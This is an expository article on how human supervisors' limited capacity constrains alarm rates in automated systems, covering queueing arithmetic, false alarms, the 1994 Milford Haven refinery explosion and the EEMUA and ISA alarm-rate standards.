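# Alarm-rate limits and human capacity in the supervision of automated systems

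## Why the person receiving alarms limits how many a system may send

Automatic equipment does most of the minute-to-minute work in a refinery, an airliner or an intensive-care ward. A supervisor (usually called an operator in older writing) watches the equipment and must step in when it needs help or goes wrong. Alarms alert the supervisor, who can deal with only so many in a given time. Engineers in several industries have come to treat that limit as a design constraint, like the rated capacity of a pump. A pump built for 100 litres a minute will not move 150 just because more liquid reaches it, so a designer who needs 150 has to change the plant.

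An alarm is a signal that asks the supervisor for a timely response; in aviation it is usually called an alert. Stanton (1994), in *Alarm initiated activities*, complained that most definitions are incomplete, for instance saying only that an alarm attracts attention or that it is a piece of information. This section focuses on the request for a response because responding takes time. The alarm rate is the number of new alarms that reach one supervisor in a set time, usually ten minutes. In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than the supervisor can handle them, and engineers commonly set the threshold at more than ten in ten minutes.

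A false alarm sounds when the condition it reports is absent. A nuisance alarm needs no response, whether or not it is accurate. For example, a low-level alarm is a nuisance when the crew is draining the tank on purpose. Such alarms can make up most of those an operator receives. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, by Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, cites Kragt and Bonten's 1983 finding that only 7% of alarms led the operator to act.

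### From one alarm to a limit

Every alarm takes some of the supervisor's time. Stanton divides the work into six activities: observing the alarm, accepting it (usually by pressing a button that stops the sound), analysing it, investigating, correcting the fault and monitoring the result. In his example, a supervisor is filling a tank through a pipe and is busy with equipment further along when an alarm signals that the pump has overheated. The cause may be a fault in the pump, an empty storage vessel, a blocked or leaking pipe, or a valve that somebody left closed. The supervisor can stop the pump, or can investigate, find the closed valve, open it and keep checking the pump until the alarm clears. Noticing the alarm takes a second, and nearly all of the work comes afterwards. The time needed to notice, understand and respond to one alarm is its handling time. Even an alarm that the supervisor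 ignores has some handling time, because deciding to ignore it takes a moment.

People have limited time and mostly deal with one fault at a time. Stanton describes experiments by Moray and Rotenberg in which people who were dealing with one fault would not act on another. Their eye movements showed that they had looked at the second fault, often many times, before they did anything about it. Moray and Rotenberg thought the most likely explanation was that people wanted to finish the first job. That makes sense, because someone who stops halfway may forget where they were. Stanton also quotes the psychologist Christopher Wickens, who found it "reasonable to approximate the human operator as a single-channel processor".

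When alarms arrive faster than the supervisor can handle them, some must wait or drop out of sight. Stanton and colleagues point out that new messages on a scrolling list can push older ones off the screen before anyone has answered them. Better displays and training shorten the handling time, and a second supervisor adds capacity, but these measures only raise the limit. The system's designers therefore have to know how many alarms its supervisors can handle in a given time.

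Old panel boards unintentionally limited the number of alarms, because each alarm needed its own lamp, wiring and space, and adding one often meant removing another. Computerised control removed these constraints. An engineer could add an alarm by typing in a location and a value, and many did so out of habit, at 20% and 80% of a variable's range.

### The arithmetic of waiting

Utilisation is the share of the supervisor's time that alarms take up, and it equals the arrival rate multiplied by the mean handling time. If six alarms arrive in ten minutes and each takes one minute to handle, utilisation is 60%. Above 100%, the backlog of unhandled alarms grows for as long as the rate lasts.

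It would be natural to conclude that anything below 100% is safe. It would be, if alarms came evenly spaced. They bunch, and an alarm that arrives during a bunch has to wait behind the others, while the quiet minutes before it are gone and cannot be saved up. In the simplest model of a queue with a single server,

mean time to completion = handling time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

where the time runs from the moment the alarm sounds to the end of the response. With a handling time of one minute the formula gives these values:

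| Alarms in ten minutes | Utilisation | Mean time to completion | Mean number of alarms waiting or in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 5 minutes | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 10 minutes | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 20 minutes | 19 |

Going from five alarms to eight adds three minutes to the average response time, and the ninth alarm adds five more. A supervisor who is busy 90% of the time has one minute in every ten free and appears to have spare capacity, but the average alarm waits nine minutes before anyone starts on it. If the overheating pump will seize after six minutes, the plant is already sending more alarms than the supervisor can handle in time.

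Above 100%, the formula no longer applies, and the backlog is the number of alarms that arrive minus the number the supervisor can handle. If thirty alarms arrive in ten minutes and each needs one minute, the supervisor handles ten and twenty remain. Clearing those takes another twenty minutes if no more arrive. If five new alarms arrive every ten minutes, they take up half of the supervisor's time, and clearing the backlog takes forty minutes. Stanton and colleagues quote a much higher rate for a major incident in a nuclear power station, an estimated 50 to 300 alarms a minute. At 50 a minute, one person would have 1.2 seconds for each alarm.

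### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that alarms arrive randomly and independently, that one person handles them one at a time, and that handling times vary randomly around a steady average. Some of these assumptions matter little. If every alarm took exactly one minute instead of one minute on average, the wait at 90% would halve, to four and a half minutes, but the curve would still rise steeply near 100%.

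The formula's assumption that alarms are independent is worse because, as Stanton notes, alarms often belong to the same event and depend on each other. One failed pump can trigger alarms for low flow, high temperature and a falling level within seconds. Alarms therefore bunch more tightly than they would if they were independent, which lengthens the wait, but one action may clear several of them, which shortens the mean handling time. The formula is best used as a guide to the general pattern, because it cannot reliably predict waits in minutes for a particular control room.

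People also don't work at a steady speed, partly because they hurry. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) treats thoroughness as something the operator can vary. Looking into the details of a task takes longer, and every task waiting in the queue meanwhile incurs a penalty. A supervisor who faces twelve alarms in ten minutes has fifty seconds for each. With twenty-four alarms, that falls to twenty-five seconds, and as the rate rises, the supervisor at some point stops diagnosing alarms and only silences them.

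Operators also skip some alarms. *Optimal Remote Estimation Over Use-Dependent Packet-Drop Channels* (2016) models an operator who handles requests from several drones. Each request adds to the operator's workload, which raises the chance that the next one is ignored. Skipping can be skilful, as in a 1972 study by Duncan that Stanton and colleagues report at third hand. When seven alarms came up together, the skilled operator never seemed to use more than four of them, and often only one. He followed the most likely path and checked selected readings.

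People who receive alarms also tire. In *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, Savla and Frazzoli (2009) modelled a queue in which the time per task depends on how busy the server has been. They proved that holding back each new task until the server's recent utilisation falls below a suitable threshold keeps the backlog bounded at the highest arrival rate any rule can sustain. In this model, giving tasks to a tired person reduces the total work done. The proof covers regular arrivals and, as *Stabilizing a Queue Subject to Action-Dependent Server Performance* (2019) notes, tasks of identical workload. In *Scheduling a Human Channel*, Bastopcu and Ulukus (2018) found a related schedule for a fixed period, in which the person works without a break up to the highest utilisation allowed, then alternates rest and work.

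These models assume that people follow the Yerkes–Dodson law, an inverted U in which performance rises with arousal up to a point and then falls. At the low end, attention fades, as happens to someone watching equipment on which very little happens. The law goes back to experiments on mice in 1908, so the theorems establish what follows if people slow down under load, but not how much a given supervisor slows down. In practice, a system can hold back a form that needs a signature, but a pump will keep overheating while the supervisor recovers.

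Some specialists object to rating people like equipment. Hollnagel and Dekker, in *The ironies of human factors* (2025), argue that their field wrongly treats the variability of human performance as a liability to control or remove. They call it an indispensable asset, without which few of the field's usual remedies would work. Duncan's operator, who picked one alarm out of seven and reasoned from there, illustrates their point. A fixed limit will therefore understate what a good supervisor can manage on a good day. But a designer cannot know in advance which six alarms that supervisor will pass over, and I would be uneasy if the plant depended on that choice.

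### Rate against workload

Removing useless alarms lowers the alarm rate and also raises the share of alarms worth reading, so it is hard to tell which change helps. Stanton and colleagues separated the two effects in an experiment. Forty-five people sorted messages in a scrolling list into four kinds of target and a class of non-targets, and worked on a puzzle about rotated shapes in any spare time. The messages came every one, four or eight seconds, and 2, 6 or 10% of them were targets. Detection was worse when messages came every second than when they came every four or eight seconds, with no difference between the two slower rates. The share of targets had no detectable effect.

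The result for rate is consistent with a queue, in which extra time doesn't help once people have enough for each message. The null result for the share of targets deserves less weight because only fifteen people worked at each level, none of them were control-room staff, and even in the list with the highest share of targets, nine-tenths of the messages were not targets.

Utilisation depends on handling time as well as alarm rate. Stanton and colleagues also describe a 1989 comparison by Sanquist and Fujita of a conventional display and an advanced one that used suppression, withholding alarms by rule. The rules removed 80% of the alarms, but people using the advanced display took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control. The advanced display also introduced colour coding, so the comparison does not establish that suppression caused these results. Suppression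 could still have caused them if the missing alarms had been helping people understand the situation, because each remaining alarm would then take longer to work out. If a fifth of the alarms each take five times as long to handle, the supervisor is as busy as before.

### Why nobody rates supervisors in bits per second

Psychologists took the idea of a person as a channel with a fixed capacity from telecommunications. Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948 measured messages in bits, where one bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. In 1952 the British psychologist W. E. Hick reported that the time people take to react to one of several lights grows with the logarithm of the number of lights. Each doubling adds about the same delay, which suggested that people process information at a constant rate in bits per second. Donald Broadbent's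 1958 theory of attention put a filter in front of a channel of limited capacity. Engineers also adopted the idea, and Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, collects their models of the operator, including Preyss and Meiry's model of a "sequential data-processing system" in which every element needs a finite time.

Bits per second failed as a rating for supervisors, partly because counting bits requires a known list of possible messages and the probability of each, which a plant in trouble doesn't provide as a row of eight lamps does. The rate a person achieves also turned out to vary with practice and with how naturally the response fits the signal, so it depends on the task as much as on the person.

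Bits measure how unexpected an alarm is, which is a poor guide to how much work it creates. An alarm that goes off every thirty seconds carries almost no information because everyone expects it, but somebody has to silence it each time. A one-in-a-thousand event carries about ten bits whether it calls for a reset or an hour of investigation. Strauch credits the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen with shifting the field from a single measure of operator performance towards the kind of task and the operator's skill and experience. The field kept the older idea that each item takes a finite amount of time to handle, so designers count alarms and minutes.

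### Rare faults and false alarms

Much of the time a supervisor spends on alarms goes to false ones, even when the detector is good. Suppose a monitor checks a machine 100,000 times and a real fault is present in one check out of 1,000. The monitor detects 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of the checks without a fault. It therefore catches 99 of the 100 faults and raises 999 false alarms in the other 99,900 checks. The supervisor receives 1,098 alarms, of which about 9% are real.

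That share is the predictive value of the alarm. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observe in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that it is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. Better detection hardly helps. Even if the system in the example detected every real event, only 9% of its alarms would be real. To make half of the alarms real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

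Suppose the monitor makes one check a second and each alarm takes the supervisor a minute to handle. Real faults alone would occupy 6% of the supervisor's time. False alarms raise that to 66%, and the longer queue increases the average response time for a real fault from just over one minute to nearly three.

False alarms also change how people respond. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four laboratory experiments with 256 participants. When people could not check alarms and at most half of the alarms were real, most people left a significant number unanswered, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Earlier experiments by Bliss and colleagues had found that most people answer roughly the share of alarms they believe to be true (probability matching), whereas a purely rational person would answer all or none,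 depending on the stakes. Access to the underlying data greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect, though the workload from other tasks affected this benefit. Checking alarms takes time, and a busy supervisor has little.

### Setting the alarm for the pair

A designer can trade false alarms against misses by moving the threshold at which the alarm sounds. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, asked where to set the threshold when a person checks the alarms. They used signal detection theory, which describes any detector by its sensitivity (how well it tells faults from noise) and its threshold (how much evidence it requires before it responds). The alarm and the supervisor are two detectors in series. The alarm picks out the moments to check, and the supervisor then examines the data and confirms or dismisses the alarm. A fault gets a response only if both detect it. They may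 also make the same errors, because they often rely on partly the same noisy evidence.

According to Sorkin and Woods, designers usually chose the threshold that gave the alarm the best detection and false-alarm rates on its own. They showed that this threshold does not give the best results for the alarm and supervisor together. Their combined performance depends heavily on how the supervisor monitors, which depends on workload, so Sorkin and Woods expected large gains from setting the alarm to suit the workload.

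The monitor from the last example illustrates this, though the numbers here are not from the cited research. At its first setting, it catches 99% of faults and sends about 6.6 alarms in ten minutes. If its readings follow bell curves of equal width with and without a fault, raising the threshold until the false-alarm rate is 0.1% lowers detection to 94% and the alarm rate to 1.2 in ten minutes. The monitor's underlying ability to distinguish faults from normal readings stays the same. The first setting is better for a supervisor with no other duties, because it catches more faults. But suppose other duties leave the supervisor time for only two alarms in ten minutes. At the first setting, the supervisor can check about 30% of the alarms, and if real alarms look the same as false ones, the supervisor and monitor together catch about 30% of faults. At the stricter setting, the supervisor can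 answer every alarm, and together they catch 94%.

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, a later analysis of the same kind, concludes that a person and an alarm together often achieve little more than the better detector of the two could alone.

Some evidence favours lower alarm thresholds. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots keep a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for possible collisions. A lower threshold, with four false alerts for every miss, made the pilots less ready to comply with an alert but improved their accuracy and tracking. Wickens and Colcombe had predicted a similar result, because pilots don't need to watch the traffic display as closely if the alerting system rarely misses a conflict. The finding limits the advice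 to cut false alarms, but more than half of the passing aircraft in the task were on a conflicting course, and about 72% of the alerts were true even at the low threshold. It is therefore weak evidence about systems in which only 9% of alarms are true.

### Takeovers, approvals and flagged records

The same arithmetic applies to any system that demands a person's time, even without a horn or a red light. Examples include a car that prompts its driver to take the wheel and a bank's fraud filter that sets a payment aside for review. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, may also pause and send an approval request, which asks a person to allow or refuse an action. Such demands arrive at some rate, take time to understand, and wait if the person is busy. When a system is looking for something rare, such as fraud, most of the cases it flags will turn out to be harmless.

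*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation keeps producing this kind of work. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves them "an arbitrary collection of tasks". They must monitor the equipment and take over when it fails. Bainbridge's examples came from process plants and flight decks, but her reasoning applies to any system that handles routine cases itself and leaves the rest to people.

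Automation also makes each alarm take longer to handle, because the cases left to the supervisor are the hard ones and the supervisor is out of practice. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor called in by an alarm has had no such preparation, and must either act on very little information or spend time finding out what is happening. Automation that cuts the number of interventions to a tenth will therefore leave more than a tenth of the workload, and a designer would have to measure how much more.

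Checking a computer's decisions is harder still. If the computer decides faster than a person can and weighs more factors, nobody can verify in real time that it is following its rules. A supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that if designers want the details checked, the computer must decide by methods and at a rate that the supervisor can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. She cited a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse because people still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer's as well.

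For emergencies, she based the limit on the time a person has to respond. If a failure requires more separate actions than a person can take in that time, the machine has to perform some of them. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

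Bainbridge also described an early attempt to make a computer adjust to the supervisor's capacity. In a 1979 experiment by Chu and Rouse, the computer took over decisions when the person had a queue of one other task while controlling by hand, or three with an autopilot running. Such a system needs to estimate workload in real time, and the person has to know which tasks the computer has taken, or the two will interfere with each other. People may also reject the help. Bainbridge quotes Sinaiko's 1972 observation that the men he studied seemed content to let the computer assign most of the work under light loads, but overrode it much more often under heavy loads.

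## The Milford Haven refinery explosion of 1994

At 13.23 on Sunday 24 July 1994, a cloud of escaped hydrocarbons exploded at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven, in south-west Wales. For almost eleven minutes before the explosion, two control-room operators had faced an alarm about every 2.3 seconds. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its investigation report in 1997. Its recommendations included limiting alarms to the number an operator can monitor. The investigators also found a faulty valve, a badly judged modification and a unit that should have been shut down, so working out how much of the accident the alarms explain takes some care.

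### From the storm to the stuck valve

The refinery's crude distillation unit separated oil into lighter and heavier fractions. The heaviest passed through a second distillation unit to a catalytic cracker, which broke large hydrocarbon molecules into the smaller ones used in motor fuel. The cracker saved energy by using hot oil from some parts of the process to heat others. This made the controls and their interactions complex, according to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre's record of the accident.

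A thunderstorm crossed the site between 7.20 and 9.00. Lightning cut the power for 0.4 seconds, and later dips repeatedly stopped pumps and coolers. Safety valves opened on the crude distillation column, and lightning ignited the vapour they released, forcing the crew to shut that unit down. The cracker lost its feed and got it back between 7.47 and 8.00, which made its liquid levels swing. Two more power interruptions followed at 8.27 and 8.29. The crew shut down the neighbouring units during the morning but kept the cracker running.

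The cracker's debutaniser was a column that separated butane and lighter gases from petrol. The valve on its liquid outlet had stuck closed, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending liquid into the column. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, once the column was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system, which led to the flare.

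A flare burns waste gas at the top of a tall stack. To keep liquid out of the flare, the gas first passes through a knock-out drum, where any liquid falls to the bottom. The cracker's drum was now receiving far more than it was designed for. Gas from the cracker normally went through the wet gas compressor for further processing, but the swinging levels and the valve trouble had shut the compressor down, so this gas went to the flare too. The crew were trying to restart the compressor while the drum filled.

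Eventually the liquid rose into the drum's outlet pipe. The pipe was meant for gas, and the refinery knew that corrosion had thinned it. It broke at an elbow and released about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour. About 30 seconds later, the cloud reached a heater about 110 metres away and exploded.

The explosion disabled the flare, so the safest course was to let the fires burn while crews cooled the vessels around them. The last fire went out two and a half days later. Twenty-six people had minor injuries and nobody died, partly because few people work at a refinery on a Sunday. The unit that held hydrogen fluoride, the most dangerous installation on the site, stood next to the cracker and survived the blast. The blast damaged even the control room, because someone had left its door open after power cuts knocked out the air conditioning. The Joint Research Centre puts the losses at about $148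 million, roughly half of it from lost business, and estimates that a tenth of Britain's refining capacity was out of action for four and a half months. A court fined the owners £200,000 plus costs.

### How the alarms were set up

The control system had about 2,040 alarms, and 87% of them were high priority. HSE's investigators found no rule for assigning priorities. Without one, an engineer who sets up alarms one at a time has little reason to rate any of them lower than the others. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, by a former HSE inspector, many of the high-priority alarms only gave information, and nothing distinguished the alarms that mattered for safety.

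Priority labels are supposed to show operators which alarms to look at first. If the alarms in a flood had the same mix of priorities as the whole system, an operator who ignored everything below high priority would still have had to deal with 239 of every 275 alarms.

The screens added a second difficulty, because each page of the alarm list showed only about 20 entries. At the rate alarms arrived in the last minutes before the explosion, new ones would fill a page in 47 seconds. An operator who spent a minute on one alarm would return to a full page of new alarms.

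Most of the alarms that engineers configure stay silent while the plant runs steadily, so their number is a poor guide to how many an operator will receive. Problems arose when one disturbance set off a large number of alarms together.

### The last eleven minutes

HSE counted 275 alarms in the 10.7 minutes before the explosion. Two operators had a combined 1,284 seconds in that time, or 4.7 seconds per alarm. In that time one of them had to notice the alarm, acknowledge it, work out what it meant and act on it, which left no time to restart a compressor.

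Later measurements give an estimate of the time the operators needed for each alarm. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) reports an average of about 49 seconds, based on video recordings of operators handling upsets in simulator training. Professional operators were quicker in an experiment described in Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, taking 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest alarm rate and almost 26 at the highest.

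| Handling time per alarm | Work in 275 alarms, for one person | Alarms two operators could handle in 10.7 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 19 seconds | 1.5 hours | 67 |
| 26 seconds | 2.0 hours | 49 |
| 49 seconds | 3.7 hours | 26 |

Even on the most generous figure, the operators had four times as much work as they could do. At 49 seconds per alarm, they could have handled fewer than one alarm in ten. Keeping up would have taken 21 people working without pause or duplicated effort. No refinery staffs a control room that way, and 21 people working on one cracker would soon have interfered with each other's work.

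The estimate is rough because many of the 275 alarms must have shared a few causes. One correct action might have cleared dozens of them, but the operators first had to work out what it was, and at Milford Haven that depended on recognizing that a valve shown as open was shut.

The count of 275 alarms is probably too low. The control system recorded alarms in several journals, and the 275 come from the only one that survived from that period. Newer entries had overwritten four others, which covered the parts of the plant closest to the fault. If each of those had held only half as many alarms as the surviving journal, the total would have been 825, leaving about a second and a half for each alarm. Nobody can recover the real number. A journal of limited size fills sooner when more alarms arrive, so the overwriting is some evidence that these four were recording many alarms before the explosion,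 although alarms set off by the explosion itself may have caused much of it.

There is less evidence about the alarm rate in the earlier hours. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a barrage of alarms that lasted five hours, and Human Factors 101 gives an estimated rate of more than one every two or three seconds for several of those hours. At one every three seconds, five hours would bring 6,000 alarms. The estimated rate is close to the one counted for the last minutes and may be partly based on it. Although the storm had passed by nine o'clock, alarms could have continued at a high rate until after one because the disturbance never settled, as liquid kept entering a column that it could not leave.

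### The alarm at 12.56

At 12.56, 27 minutes before the explosion, an alarm signalled a high liquid level in the flare drum. HSE did not identify anyone who had seen the alarm.

This alarm signalled the condition that was about to break the pipe. An operator who took 49 seconds to deal with it could have done so thirty times before the pipe broke. The crew could have stopped the feed to the cracker without finding the stuck valve or understanding how the liquid had reached the drum.

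The alarm came about sixteen minutes before the start of the period in which HSE counted 275 alarms, so that count does not describe the conditions in which the operators missed it. The evidence for those conditions is the five-hour flood of alarms and the set-up of the alarm list, where a warning about the flare drum would have looked like hundreds of others. The flood probably hid the alarm, but the surviving evidence doesn't prove it. The operators may also have glanced at the alarm and forgotten it, or taken it as one more sign of a disturbance they already knew about. Five hours of alarms that led nowhere would have made it easy to dismiss the alarm in this second way, for the same reasons that people in the cry-wolf experiments stopped responding.

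Seeing the alarm also might not have changed what the crew did. They already knew that the cracker was badly disturbed and was sending gas to the flare, and they had chosen to keep going. A full drum was a stronger reason to stop than any they had faced so far, but whether they would have stopped depends on what their training had taught them about shutting down. The Joint Research Centre lists that training as inadequate for a long upset.

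### How much the overload explains

Accounts of the accident disagree about what to call the cause. Marsh (2020), in *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture*, names the break in the corroded elbow as the basic cause and lists the alarm flood among four critical factors. HSE calls the direct cause a combination of failures in management, equipment and control systems during the upset. The accounts differ partly in their labels, since both include much the same events. It is more useful to ask what would have happened without each failure.

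If the outlet valve had worked, the debutaniser would have drained and the liquid would not have filled the flare system. HSE attributed the valve's failure to poor maintenance of the plant and its instruments, and tests after the accident showed that several of the instruments involved needed attention. The alarms did not contribute to the valve's failure, and a better alarm system would not have opened the valve or corrected the display.

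According to Marsh, an automatic system originally pumped liquid out of the flare drum at a high rate to a tank for waste oil. Years before the accident, the plant changed this to a slow recycle that returned the liquid to the cracker's own vapour recovery section, which reduced the loss of hydrocarbons and the cost of reprocessing them. On 24 July the drum therefore emptied slowly, into a unit that already had more liquid than it could get rid of. Investigators found no record of a safety assessment of the change. Of all the failures, this change did most to turn a missed alarm into an explosion. If the original pumps had removed liquid as fast as it arrived, missing the alarm at 12.56 would not have mattered.

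The displays made diagnosis harder even for an operator with time to think. No screen gave an overview of the process, so the crew could not compare at a glance how much liquid was entering and leaving each vessel. That comparison exposes a false valve reading, because if liquid keeps going into a column and none comes out, the outlet is blocked, whatever the display shows. HSE wanted operators trained to make this comparison and screens that helped them do it. The calculation is simple but takes a few undisturbed minutes. Without an overview, the operators had to piece together the plant's condition from individual alarms, but there were so many alarms that they had no time to do it.

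The decision to keep the cracker running is harder to blame on the alarms. HSE lists it as a separate failure, saying the crew should have shut the unit down. They had five hours to do so, and they didn't need a diagnosis first. When alarms come faster than an operator can handle them, that is good evidence that the plant is out of control. But somebody has to decide beforehand that this is reason enough to shut down, because a crew busy restarting a compressor is badly placed to make that judgement. HSE recommended guidance on when to begin a controlled or emergency shutdown.

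The pipe broke where it had corroded. Without the corrosion it might have held, although it was not designed to carry liquid.

The alarm overload did not start the accident, and removing it alone might not have prevented it, but it kept the crew from acting as a safeguard. The operators had five hours of warning that did not lead them to the fault, partly because of the displays and their training. At the alarm rate of the last minutes, no two people, however skilled, could have worked through the alarms.

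### Recommendation 6

In its sixth recommendation, HSE said that operators should be able to tell safety-critical alarms from others, that plants should send operators no more alarms than they can properly keep track of, and that "ultimate plant safety should not rely on operator response to a control system alarm".

The first part would have helped most at 12.56. If the flare-drum alarm had belonged to a small group with its own colour, sound or panel, operators would not have had to find it among hundreds of high-priority messages. This works only if the group stays small, and a plant that rates 87% of its alarms as high priority could easily rate too many as critical.

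The second part treats the operator's capacity as a limit on the design. It contains no number, so the industry guidance that followed had to supply one. It also doesn't specify which quantity to limit. Even if halving the 2,040 configured alarms had halved the flood, the operators would still have received about 137 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes, with time for only 26 at 49 seconds per alarm. A designer has to limit the number of alarms that can arrive together, which means working out which ones a single disturbance will set off.

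The third part applies even when the first two have succeeded, because an operator with few alarms on the screen can still misread one or be out of the room. If a missed alarm can end in an explosion, the plant needs protection that acts without the operator. The cracker had automatic shutdowns on three areas that its owners had identified as critical (the main reaction system, the wet gas compressor and a set of machines that recovered power), but not on the flare drum. Marsh concludes that a critically high level in drums of this kind should promptly start the removal of liquid, fast enough to prevent overfilling.

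The third part of the recommendation is also the easiest to overlook. The Joint Research Centre's list of lessons includes only the first two parts, and Marsh applies the third only to the drum. Yet the third part addresses a weakness that the other two cannot remove. One alarm flood disables every safeguard that depends on the same operator's attention, so ten alarms on ten separate hazards may all fail in the same quarter of an hour.

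Regulators have since turned the rule into a limit on how much risk reduction a company can claim for an alarm. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, which sets out what inspectors should expect at hazardous sites, allows companies to claim that an ordinary safety alarm with a human response reduces a risk by a factor of up to ten. To claim more, a company must design and manage the whole chain, from the sensor through the operator to the valve, to the stricter standard for safety instrumented systems. Operators may still be part of that chain. The guidance is looser than the 1997 wording might suggest, and looser than the former inspector's principle in Human Factors 101 that major-hazard safety must not depend on a human response to an alarm at all.

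A risk reduction factor of ten means that the alarm and the response together fail no more than once in ten times they are needed. At 49 seconds per alarm, the two operators at Milford Haven had time for 26 of the 275 alarms. If they had picked alarms at random, any given alarm would have gone unanswered nine times out of ten and would have reduced the risk by a factor of about 1.1. Skilled operators choose better than that, but a company that claims the full factor of ten for an alarm also assumes that the operator will have time to answer it when it arrives. The disturbances that make safety alarms necessary tend to set off many other alarms as well.

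## Alarm-rate limits in the process industries

The process industries commonly use two alarm-rate limits. Each operator should receive fewer than one alarm per ten minutes while a plant runs steadily, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. After Milford Haven, HSE asked for a limit but didn't give a number. A users' association published these two limits in 1999, and researchers later compared them with the time operators need to handle an alarm.

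### How the limit became a number

Bransby and Jenkinson (1998), in *Alarming performance*, presented a survey of chemical and power plants for HSE. According to Human Factors 101, the full report concluded that the problems seen at Texaco were widespread and preventable. Reising and Montgomery put the average rate in HSE's survey at about five alarms in ten minutes. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, cites the same survey but gives an industry average of two to four. These figures mean that operators received an alarm every two to five minutes on average.

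The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA) drew heavily on the survey for its Publication 191, a guide to alarm systems that first appeared in 1999. Its thresholds apply to a single operator:

| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Steady running, long-term average | Under 1 | Very likely to be acceptable |
| | 1 to 2 | Manageable |
| | 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding |
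| | 5 to 10 | Likely to be over-demanding |
| | Over 10 | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| First ten minutes after a major upset | Under 10 | Should be manageable |
| | 10 to 20 | Possibly hard to cope with |
| | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| | Over 100 | Definitely excessive |

The 1999 guide left gaps at 2 to 5 and at 10 to 20, and Reising and Montgomery's study supplied the wording for those rows. EEMUA qualified its "manageable" rating for the period after an upset, because even fewer than ten alarms may be difficult if several need a complex response. It expected the operator to stop using the alarm system above 100 alarms. Each of the two operators at Milford Haven was receiving about 128 in ten minutes.

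The usual threshold for an alarm flood comes from the same figures. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) counts a flood as over only when the rate drops below five alarms in ten minutes. It makes sense for the threshold to be lower at the end of a flood than at the start, because an operator who has fallen behind needs a period with few alarms to clear the backlog.

Publication 191 is guidance, so a plant may use another method that works equally well, but in practice there is pressure to follow the guide. HSE wrote in the foreword to the 2007 edition that inspectors may look for evidence that a site has applied the guide's principles or an equally effective alternative. Atkinson describes the guide and the later standards as effectively mandatory in high-hazard industries.

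The International Society of Automation (ISA) issued a formal standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. According to InTech, its main novelty was treating alarm management as a life cycle. A plant writes down its alarm philosophy, decides which alarms it needs, designs and installs them, and then keeps measuring how the system performs. In 2014, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published its own version, IEC 62682, which left out criteria specific to one country. ISA based its 2016 revision on the IEC text. According to Chemical Processing, ISA's rate targets are much the same as EEMUA's.

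The current editions are the fourth edition of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), the second edition of IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), and the 2016 edition of ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries*. According to InTech (2022), work on a new ISA version was expected to begin in 2023, but the 2016 edition was still the latest in July 2026.

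Plant & Works Engineering's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024) reports that EEMUA restructured its guide, aligned the vocabulary with the standards and added material on remote sites. IEC also replaced its clause on "non-control room considerations" with one on remote alarm systems. The new EEMUA guide still has tables for the long-term average alarm rate and for the alarms after a major upset. It also classifies alarm systems as overloaded, reactive, stable or robust.

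### The 49-second estimate

After EEMUA published its limits, people in the industry questioned whether they were appropriate, especially the upset limit. The Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, an industry research group that worked with the control-system maker Honeywell, investigated. Reising, Downs and Bayn published the findings in 2004, and Reising and Montgomery summarise them.

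The 49-second average used earlier for Milford Haven comes from recorded training sessions. The researchers sorted the operators' behaviour into types, noted how often each type occurred and how long it took, and weighted the times by the frequencies. The average therefore includes both alarms an operator dismisses at a glance and alarms that take minutes.

They then needed to decide how much of the operator's time alarms could take up. Earlier research on mental workload, by Parks and Boucek in 1989, suggested that people should not be busy for more than 80% of the time available. Ten minutes contain 600 seconds, so:

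600 × 0.8 ÷ 49 ≈ 9.8 alarms in ten minutes

The result agrees closely with EEMUA's figure, perhaps more closely than the inputs justify. The 80% ceiling is a general rule from workload research, and the 49 seconds reflect the displays and alarm practices of the time. If handling an alarm took 30 seconds, the same calculation would allow sixteen alarms, and at 90 seconds it would allow five. The result supports a limit of around ten, but it is not precise enough to distinguish ten from eight or twelve.

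Some reserve is sensible because alarms queue. At 49 seconds per alarm, the mean time to completion is about four minutes at 80% utilisation and sixteen minutes at 95%.

The limit for steady running, one alarm in ten minutes, cannot have the same basis. Handling one alarm takes 49 seconds, or 8% of that time, so an operator with nothing else to do could handle ten times as many. The stricter limit makes sense only if alarms are a small part of the operator's job during steady running.

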